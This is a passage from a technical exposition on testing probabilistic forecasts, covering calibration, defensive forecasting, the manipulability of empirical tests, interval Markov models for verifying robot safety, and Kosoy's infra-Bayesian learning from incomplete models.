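The forecaster can therefore keep his expected error at or below 0.10 without knowing the adversary's strategy. In general, N³ runs are enough for an expected error of 1/N, so 8,000 runs are enough for an error of 0.05. The proof doesn't construct the forecaster's strategy, but other researchers have constructed one. In a procedure by Foster, the forecaster randomises between two neighbouring forecasts, such as 0.45 and 0.55, so the adversary can no longer arrange for all the drops to fall on one forecast and all the safe runs on the other.

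Forecasts that pass a calibration test may be of little use. In an example by Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated.

### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster can protect himself against a Sceptic's bets in a similar way, often without tossing a coin. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, changes the order of play in the betting game. Before each run, the Sceptic announces the number of tickets, S(p), that she will buy at each possible forecast p, where a negative number means that she sells. The forecaster then picks p, which is also the price of a ticket. The Sceptic gains S(p) × (1 − p) after a drop and loses S(p) × p after a safe run.

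Suppose she thinks the chance of a drop is 0.30 and announces S(p) = 2 × (0.30 − p). She would buy 0.3 of a ticket at a price of 0.15 and sell 0.2 of one at 0.40. The forecaster announces 0.30, which makes her stake zero, so she gains nothing whatever the robot does.

If the tester's stake varies continuously with the forecast p, the forecaster can always choose a p at which she cannot gain. If she would buy at some prices and sell at others, her stake must be zero at some price in between, and he announces that price. If she would buy at every price, he announces 1, and she pays 1 for a ticket that pays at most 1. If she would sell at every price, he announces 0. Her capital therefore never grows. Combining many tests in one account doesn't help her, because a sum of continuous stakes is still continuous.

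The adversary of Oakes and Dawid can still make the robot do the opposite of what the forecasts suggest. Vovk and colleagues show that the forecasts then approach 0.5, some just below it and some just above. A drop follows every low forecast and a safe run follows every high one, but a reader who sees the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places cannot tell the two groups apart.

A Sceptic whose stake jumps could exploit the difference. Suppose she buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any price from 0.5 upwards. Her stake is never zero, and with the adversary's help she gains at least 0.5 per run from any forecaster who follows a fixed rule. A forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.501 limits her average gain to 0.001, whether or not the parcel falls. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised method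 from the continuous one by smoothing out the jumps in the Sceptic's stakes.

Defensive forecasts can be good. Vovk and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, and its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which estimates a fixed chance from the record so far. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and later rose again, slowing somewhat around 0.5. How useful the forecasts are depends on the bets they defend against. If the Sceptic's stakes don't depend on the parcels' weight, the forecasts don't need to either. If her stakes don't depend on the forecast, the forecaster can defeat her by forecasting only 0 or 1. He forecasts 1 whenever there have been more drops than the sum of his forecasts, and 0 whenever there have been fewer. His total then stays within 1 of the number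 of drops, so he passes a test that compares only the two totals, even though nobody should rely on his forecasts.

### Answering with an interval

Gupta and Ramdas let the forecaster announce a narrow interval and judge him by whichever end is closer to the outcome. A drop counts towards the upper end's record, and a safe run towards the lower end's. He can then become calibrated without randomising, even if the adversary sees the interval before choosing the outcome.

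He uses the forecasts 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and records the frequency of drops for each value. If some value's frequency is within 0.05 of it, he announces that value alone. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring values, say 0.45 and 0.55, with too many drops recorded for the lower and too few for the higher. He then announces "0.45 to 0.55". If the parcel falls, he records the drop under 0.55, which had too few, and if it arrives, he records the safe run under 0.45, which had too many drops.

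After 1,000 runs, the forecaster's calibration error is at most 0.06, of which up to 0.05 comes from the spacing of the forecasts. The remainder, at most 0.01 here, shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of runs. Gupta and Ramdas prove that no randomised method that forecasts single numbers can guarantee a rate better than 1/√T. They also limit the interval's width, which rules out the vacuous forecast.

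Their rule is generous because the outcome determines which end of the interval counts. Some Sceptics can still profit from a narrow interval. A Sceptic who knows that the adversary will answer "0.499 to 0.501" with a drop can buy a ticket at 0.501 and gain 0.499. Unless the forecaster randomises or the Sceptic's stakes are restricted, only the vacuous forecast is safe from her.

### Tests that use only the record

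Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, prove that no test in a very large class can reliably expose a forecaster who knows nothing. They define a *theory* as a complete list of forecasts, one for each possible record of earlier outcomes. A test is *future-independent* if its decision to reject a theory depends only on the outcomes so far and the theory's forecasts along the way. If such a test accepts every true theory with probability 0.95, an ignorant forecaster can choose his theory at random, with suitable odds, and pass with a probability as close to 0.95 as he likes, whatever the outcomes.

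The reasoning again uses the minimax theorem. If Nature chose the outcomes by a known random process, the expert could announce that process and pass with probability at least 0.95. The theorem then implies that he has a single way of choosing a theory at random that passes with almost the same probability against every sequence of outcomes.

The theorem covers calibration tests and the usual likelihood tests. It also covers a Sceptic who rejects when her capital reaches 20, provided her bets depend only on past outcomes and on forecasts already announced. Allowing the expert to answer with intervals can only help the expert, since a single number is an interval of zero width.

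The theorem also covers an expert who claims more precision than a valid interval gives. Suppose everybody agrees that the chance of a drop always lies between 0.10 and 0.20, and the expert claims to know the exact chance on each run. Olszewski and Sandroni note that he can pass a future-independent test of this claim without knowing the exact chances, whatever they are within the interval, so passing doesn't show that he knows them.

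### Theories that could be refuted

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it outright. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) ask whether a tester can keep out ignorant experts by requiring their theories to be falsifiable.

Suppose somebody will draw a ball from an urn that may contain balls of ten colours. The tester pays an expert 1 for a forecast that declares at least one colour impossible, and charges him 8 if that colour appears. An expert who has seen inside the urn can name the rarest colour, which has a chance of at most one in ten, so he expects to gain at least 0.2. An expert who knows nothing about the urn might lose 7 if he always names the same colour. But if he picks the colour at random, it has a one in ten chance of appearing whatever is in the urn, so he also expects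 to gain 0.2.

The trick also works with unlimited data. The expert can divide the robot's future runs into blocks of 10, 11, 12 and so on. For each block, he draws a random sequence of drops and safe runs and declares that exact sequence impossible. The data could contradict his theory in any block, so the theory is always falsifiable. But the chance that the data ever contradict it is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 and so on, which adds up to 1/512. Even a penalty 500 times the payment wouldn't deter him, and he can guard against larger penalties by starting with longer blocks.

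Contracts that pay the expert when the data support his theory fail for the same reason, if the payments meet a continuity condition. However, Olszewski and Sandroni found a contract based on refutation that separates informed experts from ignorant ones. In a version for parcels, the expert receives 0.10 for a theory and pays 1 if the robot's first drop comes after a wait to which the theory gives a probability of at most 0.05. If he says that every run has a 0.10 chance of a drop, he pays if the first drop comes after at least 29 safe runs, since 0.90²⁹ is about 0.047. An expert who knows the true chances expects to gain. An ignorant expert can't protect himself by choosing a theory at random, because whatever odds he uses, a late enough first drop would refute nearly all the theories he might have announced.

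This deters only an expert who fears the worst case. An expert who thinks the first drop is unlikely to come very late will accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) defend Popper's criterion differently, arguing that it can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire additional information.

### How a tester can respond

These results assume that the expert knows the test, may randomise and has unlimited computing power. The last assumption matters because the general theorem shows only that suitable odds exist, and finding them may be hard. Olszewski and Sandroni mention work by Fortnow and Vohra on experts with limited computing power. But such a limit would hardly help a tester who checks calibration, because the expert only needs to keep a short table of frequencies to pass.

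Olszewski and Sandroni cite Al-Najjar and Weinstein, and Feinberg and Stewart, for tests of several experts at once. The simplest comparison is a likelihood ratio between two experts. In the earlier load of 50 heavy and 50 light parcels, 15 parcels fell, all of them heavy, so an expert who always says 0.15 looks calibrated. A rival who says 0.30 for heavy parcels and 0 for light ones gave these outcomes about 124,000 times the probability that the first expert did. If the rival's forecasts are the true chances, then by Ville's inequality the probability that the ratio ever favours the ignorant expert by 20 to 1 is at most 5 per cent, however he randomises.

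The comparison works equally well for fixed models and models that update, but at least one expert must know something. It can also reward imitation if the experts see one another's forecasts. Hart notes that a forecaster can guarantee a better Brier score than any other forecaster, by a margin equal to the other's calibration error, so an expert can win just by correcting someone else's forecasts.

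*Restricting the theories.* *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a tester can screen out ignorant experts by restricting them to certain non-convex classes of theories. The restriction to the interval from 0.10 to 0.20 did not help because that class is convex. Suppose instead that the chance of a drop is always at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and the expert must say which. An expert who knows the true theory can name the likelier outcome each time and be right in about 90 of 100 runs or more. Whatever strategy an ignorant expert uses, there is some sequence on which he can expect to be right at most 50 times. A tester who demands 80 correct answers will usually tell the two apart. However, she rejects any theory outside the class without a trial, even if it is true, and few robots are predictable enough to fit this class.

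*Hiding the test.* Choosing a test at random won't reliably catch an uninformed expert who knows each test's odds of being chosen. But Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that no single way of randomising forecasts passes all future-independent tests. A tester can therefore group the runs by something she hasn't announced, such as the temperature of the gripper. If the model is fixed before deployment, she can choose the groups after the company delivers it. If it updates, she must keep them secret while it runs, because a defensive forecaster could adjust to any test he learned about.

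Some tests require the expert to hand over his whole theory in advance, and they use its forecasts for situations that have not yet occurred. Dekel and Feinberg, and later Olszewski and Sandroni, found tests of this kind that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing. However, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows that for any number of runs chosen beforehand, he can still avoid rejection for that long with almost the probability guaranteed to a true theory. Handing over the theory doesn't stop him, because he can make all his random choices at the start and write down what he would forecast after every possible record.

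Passing is harder for the expert if his model isn't allowed to respond to the record. Suppose he must announce one number for all runs, and the tester allows an error of 0.04. If the frequency of drops might be any of the ten values 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, his number can be close enough to only one of them. Even if he chooses the number at random, he has at most a one in ten chance of passing for at least one of these frequencies. A fixed interval has the same problem unless he widens it. The theorem doesn't apply to theories with a constant chance because they don't form a convex class. In a mixture of them, early drops carry information about later ones. If the tester admits such mixtures, as she would by accepting Laplace's rule, the expert can put off rejection again.

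A company that fixes its world model before deployment, with one interval for each situation the robot may meet, gives up most of the freedom an expert could use to pass a test without knowledge. It can still make the intervals too wide or fit them to test runs it has already seen. If the model updates as it runs and the company reveals only the next forecast, the tester has to use future-independent tests. She can ask for the updating rule, but that helps only as much as advance disclosure does. She can also freeze a copy of the model and test it on runs it has not learned from.

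### Experts who know and still misreport

Under the usual measures of calibration, a forecaster who knows the true chances can also lower his error by misreporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equal blocks of outcomes: fair coin tosses, then certain zeros, then certain ones. Suppose each block has 100 runs and the coin tosses produce 54 ones. An honest forecaster says 0.5 before every toss and has a small calibration error, because 54% of the outcomes were ones. If he also says 0.5 before eight of the certain zeros, his forecasts of 0.5 cover 54 ones in 108 runs and the error disappears. Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the existing measures they examined were far from truthful, and proposed one under which honesty is optimal up to a constant factor.

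*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a measure that entirely removes the temptation to misreport when the forecaster gives all his forecasts in one batch, before he sees any outcomes. In August 2026, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can do this when he forecasts run by run, if it must also give calibrated forecasts a low error and miscalibrated ones a high error as the number of runs grows. Suppose ten fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, are followed by ten runs that are certain to come out 1. Once in 1,024 times, the tosses all come out 0. If the forecaster then honestly switches to forecasting 1, his ten forecasts of 0.5 have met only zeros. If he keeps saying 0.5, his forecasts of 0.5 meet ten zeros and ten ones, and he looks perfectly calibrated. This example applies to measures that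 ignore the order of the runs, and a longer argument covers the rest.

The temptation to forecast dishonestly can at least be made very small. Gokul and colleagues take an ordinary error measure, subtract an allowance for luck, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Under the new measure, the ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of runs grows.

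All this work concerns single-number forecasts, but the same padding can make a failing interval forecast pass. Suppose a model has forecast "0.10 to 0.20" for 100 runs, and 30 of them ended in drops. If the model updates its forecasts as results come in, it can repeat the interval on 50 more runs that it could have forecast to be safe. With no drops in those runs, the group has 30 drops in 150 runs, a frequency of exactly 0.20, which is within the interval. A model that fixed its forecasts before the first run could not have added the 50 runs in response to the earlier drops.

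## Interval Markov models checked against new runs

The forecasts so far each concerned one event, such as whether the robot drops its parcel on the next run. To prove something about a whole journey, a verifier needs a model of how each step leads to the next. Engineers often use a Markov decision process, which lists the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every next state after each action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. In an *interval* Markov decision process, the modeller gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability instead of a single number.

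Suppose a robot has a 0.01 to 0.03 chance of breaking down at each step of a 50-step route. Its chance of reaching the end is then between 0.97⁵⁰ (about 0.22) and 0.99⁵⁰ (about 0.61). The interval for breaking down at each step is two percentage points wide, but the interval for completing the route is 39 points wide. If the safety specification requires at least an even chance of arriving, the verifier can't prove that the robot meets it unless the upper limit on the chance of breaking down at each step is lowered to about 0.0137 or less.

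### Verifying against the worst probabilities

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe robust verification as a game. The robot's controller picks the actions, and an adversary called nature picks probabilities from the intervals to make the result as bad as possible. The verifier works backwards from the end of the journey, much as the Sceptic did to find her price for a bet on two runs:

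1. Give every final state a value, such as 1 for arriving and 0 for breaking down.
2. For each action in each earlier state, find the probabilities within the intervals that give the lowest expected value.
3. Choose the action for which this lowest value is highest, and give the state that value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Step 2 is easy when the limits are intervals. The verifier first gives every next state its lower probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and raising each one to its upper limit until nothing is left. In the model with parcels on time, late or dropped, the lower limits are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, which leaves 0.30. The verifier adds 0.10 to "dropped" and 0.20 to "late". This produces the distribution that gave the company its lowest expected profit, 0.2 per run.

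Judging actions by their worst case can change which one is best. Suppose the robot can also take an 80-step detour with a 0.008 to 0.012 chance of breaking down at each step. Its chance of completing the detour is between 0.38 and 0.53. The short route has the better best case, 0.61, but the detour is the better choice under robust verification because its worst case is 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the short route.

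### Rectangularity

The procedure assumes rectangularity, meaning that each probability can take any value in its interval regardless of the values the others take. Grünwald and Halpern used a similar condition to determine when conditioning is sharply calibrated. In practice, the unknown probabilities are often linked. Suppose the 50-step route has 25 steps in each of two aisles, and a worker spends the whole day in one of them. The chance of a breakdown is 0.03 per step in his aisle and 0.01 in the other. Whichever aisle he is in, the robot completes the route with probability 0.99²⁵ × 0.97²⁵, or about 0.36. A rectangular model gives a range from 0.22 to 0.61 because it includes the impossible cases where he is in both aisles or in neither.

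A proof for the rectangular model also holds for the linked model, because the rectangular model contains every linked combination and more. The extra combinations may prevent the verifier from proving something that is true of the linked model. They also make the rectangular model harder to refute, since a tester who checks each interval separately will never notice that the link between them is wrong.

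Engineers accept this because links make the computation harder. Suilen and colleagues cite results by Wiesemann and colleagues for models with convex sets of probabilities and rewards that count less the later they come. In these models, a computer can find the worst value of a given plan in polynomial time if rectangularity holds. Otherwise, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

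A link can also change how the robot should choose. Suppose the worker is in the left aisle with probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise in the right one, and the robot can take either aisle. If nature picks the probability after seeing the robot's choice, the robot has a 0.9 chance of meeting him either way. If nature must pick first, the robot can reduce that chance to 0.5 by tossing a fair coin. In a similar example from Suilen and colleagues, nature can limit the expected reward to 55 if it sees the action, but only to 75 if it doesn't.

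It matters less whether the transition probabilities must be the same each time the robot returns to a state. For rectangular models, Iyengar showed that the worst expected reward is the same either way. On the 50-step route, the worst case is a probability of 0.03 at every step, even if the probability is allowed to vary. The same safety proof can therefore hold whether the interval is read as bounding one fixed probability or a changing one, although different data would refute the two readings.

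### Programs with named unknowns

A modeller who wants to keep the links can write them down in a small language that Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) present in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*. The language is built inside the programming language Haskell. Its programs can toss ordinary coins, whose bias is known, and *Knightian* coins, whose bias is unknown. Each Knightian coin has a name, and two of these coins share an unknown bias exactly when they have the same name.

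In one example, a fair coin sends the program into one of two branches. The first branch gains 10 with some unknown probability, and the second loses 10 with the same probability, so the expected score is 0 whatever that probability is. If the program instead gives the probability a different name in each branch, the two values can differ, and the expected score can be anything from −5 to 5.

Another example is a robot that starts at the first of three points and makes two moves, each of which takes it forward one point with a chance of 0.6 to 0.9. It reaches the third point with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. If the chance for the second move must be the same wherever the first one ended, the robot stops at the middle point with a probability of at most 0.48. In a rectangular model, the chance for the second move can be 0.9 from the first point and 0.6 from the middle, which raises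 that maximum to 0.60.

Exact bounds take much longer to compute as the number of unknowns grows, because the computer has to try every combination of their extreme values, and k names give 2ᵏ combinations. Liell-Cock and Staton also offer a much faster method that handles the intervals in a single pass. However, it doesn't keep track of shared names, so it returns −5 to 5 for the program whose expected score is exactly 0. As in a rectangular model, these bounds contain the true value but are wider than necessary.

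### Intervals from counts

Engineers often get their intervals by counting what happened in test runs. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe a standard method based on Hoeffding's inequality. The interval extends from the observed frequency by

δ = √(log(2/γ) / 2N)

in each direction, where N is the number of trials of an action in a state and γ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability.

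If the robot breaks down 200 times in 10,000 steps and γ is 0.05, then δ is 0.0136 and the interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.034. The worst-case chance of completing 50 steps is then 0.18. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval than necessary here because it doesn't use the fact that breakdowns are rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, runs from about 0.017 to 0.023 and raises the worst-case chance to 0.31.

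The whole model contains the true system only if *every* interval contains its probability. With 100 independent intervals that each have a 5 per cent chance of missing, all 100 would be right only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The usual remedy is to divide the 5 per cent error rate among the intervals, which gives each a γ of 0.0005. The chance that at least one interval misses is then at most 5 per cent, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. For 10,000 trials, this increases δ by only about half, from 0.0136 to 0.0204.

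Suilen and colleagues instead write that they divide δ itself by the number of transitions. This looks like a slip, because it would make the intervals narrower as the model grows, and their stated guarantee that the true system lies in the model with probability at least 1 − γ would not follow.

When an engineer says "with confidence 95 per cent, the model contains the system", she means that if she repeated her procedure many times, collecting new data and building a model each time, at least 95 per cent of the models would contain all the true probabilities. The errors in the remaining models may be of any size. The guarantee also requires independent trials, a system that doesn't change, and states that include everything relevant. If breakdowns depend on the battery and the states leave it out, no single breakdown probability per state is correct. She must also fix the number of trials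 in advance, unless she uses intervals based on betting, which stay valid whenever she stops.

The confidence level also limits the guarantee a proof can give. Suppose a verifier uses a model with 95 per cent confidence to prove that the robot fails on at most one trip in a million. Before anyone collects the data, the best guarantee for a later trip is a failure chance of at most about 5 per cent, because the model's intervals may miss the true probabilities. A one-in-a-million guarantee requires the chance of a wrong model to be about that small too.

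### A system that relies on its camera

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses interval models for systems in which a neural network estimates a position from a camera image and a controller acts on the estimate. The engineers know the controller and the laws of motion, but not how often the network makes errors, which depends on the environment. The method has three stages.

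In the first stage, *abstraction*, they divide the space of positions and speeds into tiles and the network's estimates into bins. For each tile, they count how often the network's estimate falls into each bin and turn the counts into Clopper–Pearson intervals. They then apply the controller and the laws of motion to the corners of each tile to find which tiles the system could reach next. If there are several, the adversary chooses among them.

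The second stage is *verification*. A program called PRISM computes the lowest probability, 1 − β, with which the interval model meets the specification.

These two stages give a nested guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α over the training data, the model contains the real system. If it does, the real system is at least as safe as the model's worst case, so each of its journeys meets the specification with probability at least 1 − β.

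The procedure as written doesn't fully meet this guarantee, for three reasons. First, it divides α among the bins within each tile but not among the tiles, so in a model with 576 tiles and an α of 0.05, up to 29 tiles on average could have at least one wrong interval. Second, it computes intervals only for estimates that occurred in training. An estimate with a 1 per cent chance of occurring will be absent from 200 samples 13 per cent of the time, and a model that then gives it zero probability doesn't contain the real system. Third, it checks only the corners of each tile, which can miss what a neural controller does in the middle.

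*Validation*, the third stage, tests whether the model also fits a new environment. For each tile, the engineers start with a uniform prior over all possible lists of estimate probabilities and update it with counts from the new environment. They then sample lists from the updated distribution and record the share whose probabilities all fall within the tile's intervals.

With the parcel interval of 0.10 to 0.20 and no data, the share is 10 per cent. It is about 84 per cent if 100 new runs produce 15 drops, and about 0.7 per cent if they produce 30. A low share can mean either that the data contradict the interval or that there are too few data. The share also grows with the width of the interval, and it is always 100 per cent for the vacuous forecast.

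Peper and colleagues use the median score over the tiles as the score for the whole model, because tiles with little data would pull down the lowest score. But their second theorem, which transfers the safety proof to the new environment, requires the probability that *all* the tiles are right. The median can be far higher. If twenty independent tiles each scored 0.78, the median would be 0.78, but the probability that all were right would be only 0.007. Even the lowest score, which they call conservative, is only an upper limit on the probability the theorem requires.

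### The two case studies

The first case study is a simulated vehicle on a 12 by 12 field. It must get within 2 units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using only noisy estimates of the target's position. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles and 200 estimates per tile, which produced about 16,000 transitions. With an α of 0.05, PRISM proved a success probability of at least 0.69 from the far corner and up to 0.84 from nearer positions.

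They then collected four new sets of 1,000 journeys in the same environment. The vehicle succeeded every time, and the median scores were between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten other environments, they shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units, which cut the success rate to between 2.5 and 51 per cent. All ten scored 0.

This separation is perfect, but the cases were easy. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as different only if its success rate lay clearly outside the range PRISM had computed, and they left out smaller shifts because they couldn't classify them. An engineer would most need the test for those smaller shifts, since it's obvious without a test that something is wrong when half the journeys fail.

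They also varied the size of the tiles:

| Tile width | Proved success probability | Median validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Large tiles make the proof almost worthless, because the adversary can choose among too many next tiles. The last row is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, where the tile width was also 0.5 and α was also 0.05, but the highest value proved was 0.84.

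The second case study is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and PRISM proved that the car reaches the top within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991. However, the two starting points reported for this result are on the final slope, with the car at or near top speed and a few steps from the goal, so the proof doesn't cover the difficult part of the task.

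In both studies, a smaller α gave wider intervals, which raised the validation score and lowered the proved success probability. Engineers can therefore get a model that fits a new environment if they accept a lower proved probability.

A low score doesn't show that the new environment is dangerous. If the robot on the 50-step route has a 0.005 chance of breaking down at each step in a new warehouse, that chance is below the interval from 0.01 to 0.03, and the robot completes the route 78 per cent of the time. For a safety proof, the engineers could test only the limits that the worst case depends on, here the upper one.

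### Intervals that adapt

When new data contradict an interval, the modeller can change it. Suilen and colleagues do this with a Bayesian rule from Walter and Augustin. Each interval has a *strength*, given as a lower and an upper figure for the number of earlier trials it stands for. If an outcome occurs k times in N new trials, a limit P with strength n becomes

(nP + k) / (n + N)

As long as the observed frequencies stay within the current limits, the rule uses the upper figure for n, and the interval changes slowly. If any outcome from a state is more frequent than its upper limit, the rule updates all the upper limits with the lower figure, which gives the data more weight. If any outcome is less frequent than its lower limit, the rule updates all the lower limits in the same way.

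Suppose the interval of 0.10 to 0.20 for dropped parcels has a strength of 50 to 500. If 15 of 100 new parcels are dropped and the other outcomes also stay within their limits, the interval narrows slightly, to between 0.108 and 0.192. If instead 30 are dropped, 15 are late and 55 are on time, only the upper limit for drops is exceeded, and the interval widens to between 0.133 and 0.267.

The result is different if the model distinguishes only between dropped and delivered parcels. Thirty drops then also put the delivery frequency below its lower limit of 0.80, so the rule uses the lower strength for both ends. The drop interval becomes 0.233 to 0.267. This is narrower than the original interval, even though the data contradicted the original, and it still excludes the observed drop frequency of 0.30.

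Because each update adds N to the strength, an interval with a long record would barely move when the true probability changes. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength. Suppose an action had a 0.95 chance of success over 10,000 trials, then succeeded in only 5 of the next 100. Without the cap, an interval limit of 0.95 falls to 0.94, but with a cap of 100 it falls to 0.50.

They tested this on a chain of 30 states. Each of three actions either moved the learner forward, with probability 0.95, 0.5 or 0.05 depending on the action, or sent it back to the start. After 100 to 100,000 journeys, the experimenters swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the worst. Only the adaptive intervals, and not single-number estimates or UCRL2 (an established learning algorithm), led to the best plan both before and after the swap. Lower caps made the intervals adapt faster. The learner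 also had to deviate from its preferred action a fifth of the time, because otherwise it would have had little chance to discover that an action it had given up was now the best.

### Repair or rejection

The adaptive rule makes no allowance for chance variation. It treats the interval from 0.10 to 0.20 as contradicted after 21 drops in 100 runs, while the binomial test requires 28. This sensitivity does little harm in planning, because a mistaken adjustment fades as more data arrive.

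It matters more for a proof. The specification allows 250 expected drops in 1,000 runs, and the verifier could prove that the system met it from an upper limit of 0.20. After 30 drops in 100 runs, the test rejects the model and the proof no longer holds. Repairing the model doesn't restore the proof, because the new upper limit of 0.267 allows 267 expected drops. But if the true chance is 0.26 and 26 of the 100 parcels fall, the repaired upper limit is 0.24. The verifier can then again "prove" that at most 240 drops are expected, when the true figure is 260.

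The test doesn't reject the original interval on 26 drops either, but the tester can calculate the test's error rates. The repaired interval has no stated probability of containing the true value. Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that it converges on the true probability if the system stays the same, but the proof doesn't limit the error after 100 runs. A new Clopper–Pearson interval from the same 100 runs is about 0.18 to 0.36, and the verifier would rightly fail to prove the specification from it. Clopper–Pearson intervals also have no guarantee when the environment changes. Hoeffding intervals have the same problem, so Suilen and colleagues left theirs out of the swap experiment.

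A model that repairs itself after every contradiction is also hard to refute, like the forecasters who adjusted to the tester's record. The company can avoid this by freezing a copy of the verified model and letting a Sceptic bet against that copy's intervals while the robot works. The robot can meanwhile plan with the repaired intervals, but the company should claim a new proof only after it has built new intervals with a stated confidence and the verifier has checked the specification against them.

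## Infra-Bayesian learning from incomplete models

An interval Markov model allows ranges for its transition probabilities, but the modeller still has to list every state the system can be in and every state that can follow it. Engineers did this for a simulated field of 12 by 12 units, but nobody could do it for a warehouse full of people. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has developed a theory of learning from models that describe only part of the world. She and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, named it infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

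### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a full probability distribution over everything it may observe, and a prior probability for each one. If the true distribution is on the list, a classical theorem guarantees that the learner's predictions will come to match it. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example in which the true distribution is not on the list. Her learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and predicts with Laplace's rule. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the predicted probability of heads settles at one half, which is wrong but tolerable. If the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction never settles. After 21 heads and 10 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of two thirds, and the next 32 tosses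 are all tails.

No list of hypotheses that a learner can handle will contain the real world, even if that pattern is added. The learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the learner, but the world contains the learner and other agents just as complex. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents are in effect certain that the world is simple, and that being certain of something false leads to trouble.

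A reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose a learner must find out whether an unknown function returns the size of a network's largest fully connected group of points or of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart with one query, using a network of n points that are all connected to each other. The first function returns n and the second returns 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no list broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe would be feasible to learn from. That seems right for a robot in a warehouse, but it is an unproven judgement about plausible lists.

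### Hypotheses that leave something out

An *incomplete model* is a credal set over whole sequences of observations. Kosoy's standard example is a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The set contains every distribution under which the even bits are 0 with certainty, regardless of how the odd bits are distributed. The model is therefore true even if the odd bits follow a pattern that no computer could produce.

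In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), host Daniel Filan asked what one would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy first answered that it is unclear what the average would be in an infinite-dimensional space. Her earlier interview gives the more practical reason that any average makes definite predictions about the odd bits.

Suppose the average treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, and they all turn out to be 1. A rival hypothesis predicts the odd bits perfectly but gives each even bit only a 0.9 chance of being 0. After 20 bits of each kind, the rival assigns the data about 127,000 times the probability that the average does. A Bayesian with only these two hypotheses would then put the chance that the next even bit is 0 at about 0.9, even though the average predicts the even bits perfectly.

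Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, gives other examples of incomplete models. In one, each odd-numbered observation repeats the one before it. In another, an observation has three possible values, each with a probability of at least 0.1. This model fits any process seen through a sensor that reports a value at random 30 per cent of the time. The parcel interval is also an incomplete model, since it limits the chance of a drop on each run but does not specify where people walk or when the battery fails.

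### Gamblers for each hypothesis

Kosoy's forecaster gives a single distribution over all future observations and updates it after each one. The credal sets are now the hypotheses, and a gambler bets on behalf of each one.

The gambler for the hypothesis that the chance of a drop is between 0.10 and 0.20 bets only when the forecast is outside that range. If the forecaster says 0.30, she sells tickets at that price and expects to gain at least 0.10 on each, provided her hypothesis is true. If he says 0.05, she buys tickets. If he says 0.15, she does nothing. The same idea works for any closed convex set of distributions. Whenever the forecast lies outside the set, some quantity has a higher expected value under every member of the set than under the forecast, and the gambler buys that quantity at the forecaster's price.

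Each round then has four steps:

1. Every gambler announces what she would bet at each possible forecast. Her bets grow with the distance between the forecast and her set.
2. The rules cap each gambler's losses and scale down the bets, so that all the gamblers together can never lose more than a fixed amount, however long the list of hypotheses is.
3. The forecaster chooses a forecast at which the gamblers' combined bet cannot gain, whatever happens. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists.
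4. Everyone sees the next observation.

The gamblers never gain as a group, so one can win only what the others lose, and the cap limits those losses. But a gambler with a true hypothesis would win without limit if the forecasts kept straying from her set by more than some fixed distance, so the forecasts must eventually stop straying that far. Kosoy's main theorem is that, with probability 1, the forecasts converge to every true hypothesis on the list. For example, if one true hypothesis fixes the even bits and another limits the noise in a sensor, the forecasts come to satisfy both.

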